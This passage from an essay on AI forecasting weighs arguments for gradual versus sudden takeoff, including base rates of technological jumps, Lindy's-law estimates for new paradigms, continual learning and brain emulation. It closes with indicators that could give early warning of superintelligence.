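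Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has long argued for a gradual takeoff. He thinks a worse version of a technology nearly always comes before a good one. If the good version would be enormously valuable, the worse one is valuable enough that investors will fund scaling it up while it is still inefficient. The world would then see years of increasingly useful systems. Christiano expected world output to double within a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

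He would also expect developers to use the advantages of software early. A system that is less clever than a person can make up for it with speed, size or many copies, so those advantages would already be in use when it reached human level. Byrnes replies that some problem would still have to let the paradigm produce impressive results but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one.

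Greenblatt suggests that the time needed to make the new paradigm efficient could provide warning. The first version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime to match top experts. Closing that gap would take nearly four years at the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, or about ten years at a twofold gain. The disagreement between Greenblatt and Byrnes therefore depends on how inefficient the first impressive version is. Byrnes thinks most of the tuning will happen while nobody is paying attention. Greenblatt thinks people will reach the goal early by brute force, and he expects someone with a large cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

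Greenblatt also expects developers to combine an early version with language models, or to train it partly by imitation, which would make it useful sooner, while it is less capable. Byrnes replies that imitation might hinder a brain-like learner, because a system trained to imitate would repeat things it hears but doesn't understand, whereas a person would ask about them.

Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about AlphaZero. Byrnes cites it as an example of a system that took a lot of work to reach a skilled human level and then very little to go far beyond it. Greenblatt estimates from DeepMind's published training curves that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

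Whether a 30- to 300-fold increase in compute is a lot depends on how much compute the paradigm needs to first reach skilled human level. If that requires the largest run any developer can afford, the increase takes 2.3 to 3.8 years when compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If it requires only Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP, 300 times as much is 6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of what GPT-4 used in 2022, and the large AI companies could supply that immediately.

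Christiano's argument is strong if a scaling law exists but nobody has measured it, or if people are using the wrong metric. Weak but useful systems would be on sale, and one of the many people testing them would probably find the law. The argument is much weaker if the paradigm needs little compute, because developers who don't need investors have no reason to sell a weak version.

If capability depends on crossing a threshold, warning time depends on whether an incomplete version does anything useful. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* pointed out that evolution found the brain's algorithm through small changes, each of which had to help on its own. If the algorithm contains 20 separate innovations, a system with half of them should already do something. A further comment compared copying a brain to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed the engine from cruder machines that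 all worked, but someone who copies it part by part may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. So developers copying the brain's algorithm might not get useful partial versions, even if evolution did.

Greenblatt put the chance of an extreme version of the scenario at about 3%. In that version, a small team with less computing power than 32 high-end chips goes from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-funded group has built powerful AI. This is narrower than Byrnes's forecast, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt also counts the huge investment in AI as evidence for gradual progress over sudden takeoff, by a factor of about two to one, so someone who had thought the two equally likely would now give sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

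### How often does technology jump?

AI Impacts searched 38 trends in the history of technology for sudden jumps and found ten events that each moved some measure ahead by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years. The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers looked for trends where they expected jumps.

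Taken at face value, that rate gives any one trend a 1% chance of a century-sized jump in the next ten years. Much smaller jumps would matter for AI. Greenblatt estimates a chance of perhaps 10% that a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress will happen before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% that one will happen before superintelligence. He equates two years of progress very roughly with a 400-fold increase in effective compute.

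Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the potential profits are extreme. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. Suitcases are a poor guide to AI, since few people were trying to improve them. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison because a chain reaction dies out unless there is a critical mass of uranium, above which it grows explosively. Physicists could calculate that mass before they had enough uranium to test it, so an abrupt result need not surprise people who understand the mechanism.

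A base rate doesn't explain why the next jump would happen. Some past jumps may have been smooth in a measure that nobody recorded, and others may have been real thresholds. The rate is still a useful check on anyone who feels certain either way. It applies least well if a paradigm needs very little compute, because most technologies in the record took factories, ships or large teams to improve.

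### When might a new paradigm arrive?

Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, responds to people who say that AI is far off because it needs a new paradigm. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years can be expected to last about T more. Transformers were nine years old when he wrote, so the median wait for an equally important invention is nine years. If the starting point is instead modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years.

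The full range of dates follows from one assumption, that today is a random point in the interval between two breakthroughs. The chance that the next one comes within t years is then

P = t / (T + t)

For T = 9, the chance is 10% within one year, 25% within three, 50% within nine and 75% within 27. For T = 16, it reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even people who think AI needs a breakthrough as large as deep learning should allow a 25% chance of it within about five years.

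The formula uses no information about AI except one date, and the result depends heavily on which date is chosen. Starting from reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, would give a median of two years. Alexander treats his figures as an upper limit because there are now more researchers than ever and AI is beginning to help them. In 2025, Byrnes guessed 5 to 25 years. Lindy's law with T = 9 puts only 38% of the probability in that range and most of the rest before it.

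Alexander also thinks that a new paradigm would barely change existing forecasts. He expects that companies won't risk switching while language models keep improving with scale. If that stops, he thinks they will try alternatives for a few months, and progress will then continue from the same level at about the same rate. This is plausible if the new method needs a lot of compute, because only companies that already have that compute could use the method. But if ten chips are enough, a small group could develop the paradigm while language models were still improving, and its progress wouldn't have to continue from their level or at their rate.

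Alexander's argument also implies that a new paradigm would give less warning than earlier ones did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he attributes most of that time to scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a company that believed in a new method could give it enormous amounts of compute almost immediately. The method's scaling law could therefore go unmeasured until the first very large run.

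### Would developers fit a law before spending heavily?

A company about to spend a billion dollars on an unfamiliar method will want evidence that the result justifies the cost, and the obvious way to get it is a series of small runs of increasing size. If the method has a scaling law that hasn't been measured, someone will therefore almost certainly measure it before the most expensive run. The company itself will then have advance warning, though it may keep the result secret.

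The same incentive helps when the usual metric is wrong. Developers who see erratic scores will look for a measure that changes more smoothly, as researchers did for video games. But they may stop looking once they can choose a good network size, and knowing the best size doesn't tell them what the system will be able to do.

If a paradigm has a real threshold, below which scaling brings no measurable improvement, smaller runs provide no trend to fit. Cautious companies would not invest, which would delay the paradigm but leave everyone ignorant of what it could do at larger scale. A company that tried a huge run anyway could pass both the threshold and the dangerous level of capability in that same run.

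If little compute is enough, nobody has to spend heavily, so the incentive to forecast results before a run disappears. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost about $200,000. At that price, the 2 × 10^22 FLOP in Byrnes's scenario would cost about $13,000. Few companies would ask for a forecast before approving that amount, and a researcher would learn more by doing the run.

### Systems that keep learning after release

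Continual learning is one candidate for a new paradigm. A continual learning system keeps changing its parameters after release, as people keep learning at work. Language models can use notes and long inputs, but their parameters normally stay fixed during use.

A forecast made before release would soon be out of date. Byrnes gives the example of a superintelligence that has never come across cryptocurrency. It might fail every question about the subject when tested, and the safety report would accurately record that failure. It might then spend a day reading and experimenting and end up knowing more than any human expert.

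Equal scores at release can also hide very different rates of learning. Suppose two systems both fail half the time on some task when they are released. Suppose also that each one's failure rate follows

F = 50% × (1 + h/1,000)^(−a)

where h is the number of hours of experience since release. With 10,000 copies that share everything they learn, a week adds 1.68 million hours. If a is 0.1, the failure rate falls to 24%. If a is 0.3, it falls to 5%.

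In this example, the developer could estimate a by letting both systems practise in a closed test and measuring them after 10, 100 and 1,000 hours. But the developer would then have to extrapolate far beyond the test. Together, the 10,000 copies accumulate 1,000 hours of experience in six minutes, and almost 1,700 times that by the end of the week. The missing law therefore relates ability to experience after release, so forecasters need to plot ability against that experience, not only against training compute.

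Developers can also make such a system easier to forecast. They could collect what the copies learn, use it to train a new version every month, and test that version before anyone uses it. This is slower, but each test then applies to the system people are using. If every copy learns continuously and separately, there may be thousands of different systems to test. Limits on the number of copies, or on how much they share, would slow the growth of h directly.

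Byrnes doubts that language models can learn in this open-ended way. He expects a model that trains on its own conclusions to lock in its mistakes and gradually get worse. If he is right, simple versions of continual learning will fail in an obvious way, and a system that keeps improving for months on its own output would be an important signal.

### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would mean scanning a particular brain in great detail and simulating it on a computer. The brain-like AI that Byrnes expects would learn the way the brain does, without copying anyone's brain.

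A brain emulation would have to pass a severe threshold before it showed much ability. Simulating half a brain would not give half the ability of a whole one, and a simulation with the wrong connection strengths may produce only noise. Emulation also involves no training run, so forecasters would have no loss to extrapolate. But they could easily track how much brain tissue laboratories can scan, how many errors laboratories make in tracing the connections, how fast computers can simulate the result, and how well the simulation predicts recordings from living animals.

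The largest complete wiring diagrams show what such a record might look like. Researchers published one for a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986 and one for an adult fruit fly with about 140,000 in 2024, so the number of neurons doubled every 4.3 years on average. At the same rate, a mouse brain of 70 million neurons would follow in the early 2060s and a human brain of 86 billion after 2100.

These dates are extrapolated from only two data points, so they deserve little trust, and better scanners or AI that traces connections automatically could bring them forward by decades. The order of the steps is easier to predict than their timing. A project would almost certainly map a mouse brain before a human one, and it would need expensive microscopes and a great deal of storage, which are hard to hide, so people would have years to notice.

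A wiring diagram is also only part of an emulation. Decades after mapping the roundworm's wiring, researchers were still trying to simulate its full behaviour, because the diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes. A simulation that predicts the behaviour of a worm or a fly would therefore be a better sign of progress than another large scan.

How abruptly emulations arrive depends on whether scanning or computing power is ready last. If scanning is ready first, emulations will initially be slow and expensive, then improve at a visible pace as computing costs fall. If computers are ready first, thousands of fast copies could follow the first accurate scan within days. So a forecaster needs to follow both trends.

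Tracking emulation could still miss the more dangerous event. Partial scans might help researchers discover how the brain learns, and they could then build brain-like AI without finishing an emulation. Byrnes similarly thinks that once people understand the brain in outline, some 100,000 existing neuroscience papers will help them fill in the details quickly. In that case, progress towards a mouse emulation would still look slow shortly before brain-like AI arrived.

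### What forecasters could still use

Forecasters can widen their intervals to allow for methods they aren't tracking. Suppose a scaling law for language models gives a 5% chance of some capability within three years, and Alexander's rule gives a 25% chance that a new paradigm as important as the transformer appears in that time. If one in ten such paradigms would produce the capability within the three years, the total rises only to about 7%, so a small chance of surprise is no reason to discard the original law. If half of them would, the total rises to 17%. The forecast therefore depends on a fraction that nobody knows, and the calculation also assumes that the two routes are independent.

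Small-scale tests of unfamiliar methods are cheap, and they should measure slopes as well as scores. Suppose a new method has twice the error of the standard one at 10^18 FLOP, and both errors fall as power laws towards zero. The new method will catch up after compute has grown by a factor of

2^(1/d)

where d is the difference between the two exponents. If d is 0.1, the factor is about 1,000 and the curves cross at 10^21 FLOP. If d is 0.05, the factor is about a million and they cross at 10^24. A leaderboard would show the new method losing badly in both cases. The experiments by Lourie's team on loss floors show how easily such a crossing can turn out to be wrong, so a steep slope is a reason to pay for the next larger run rather than to announce a date.

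If testers suspect a threshold, they can set easier versions of the task, as in Hex and school maths, or run each system many more times.

If forecasters published a steep curve for an obscure method, every laboratory would know where to look. Byrnes avoids describing some of his own ideas for this reason. Forecasters may have to share the most worrying results privately with governments or safety institutes, which would leave the public with less warning.

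If a paradigm needs only ten chips, records of chip sales and data centres will give little warning. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train such a system. Better indicators are what researchers work on and how much they achieve with few resources, including little training data. A child hears very roughly 100 million words by adolescence, while Marin's largest model trained on 18 trillion tokens. A system that learned to use language well from as little text as a child hears would be an important warning, even if it scored below every commercial chatbot. It would also be an important warning if a group of leading researchers left language models for the same neglected method, or suddenly stopped publishing about it.
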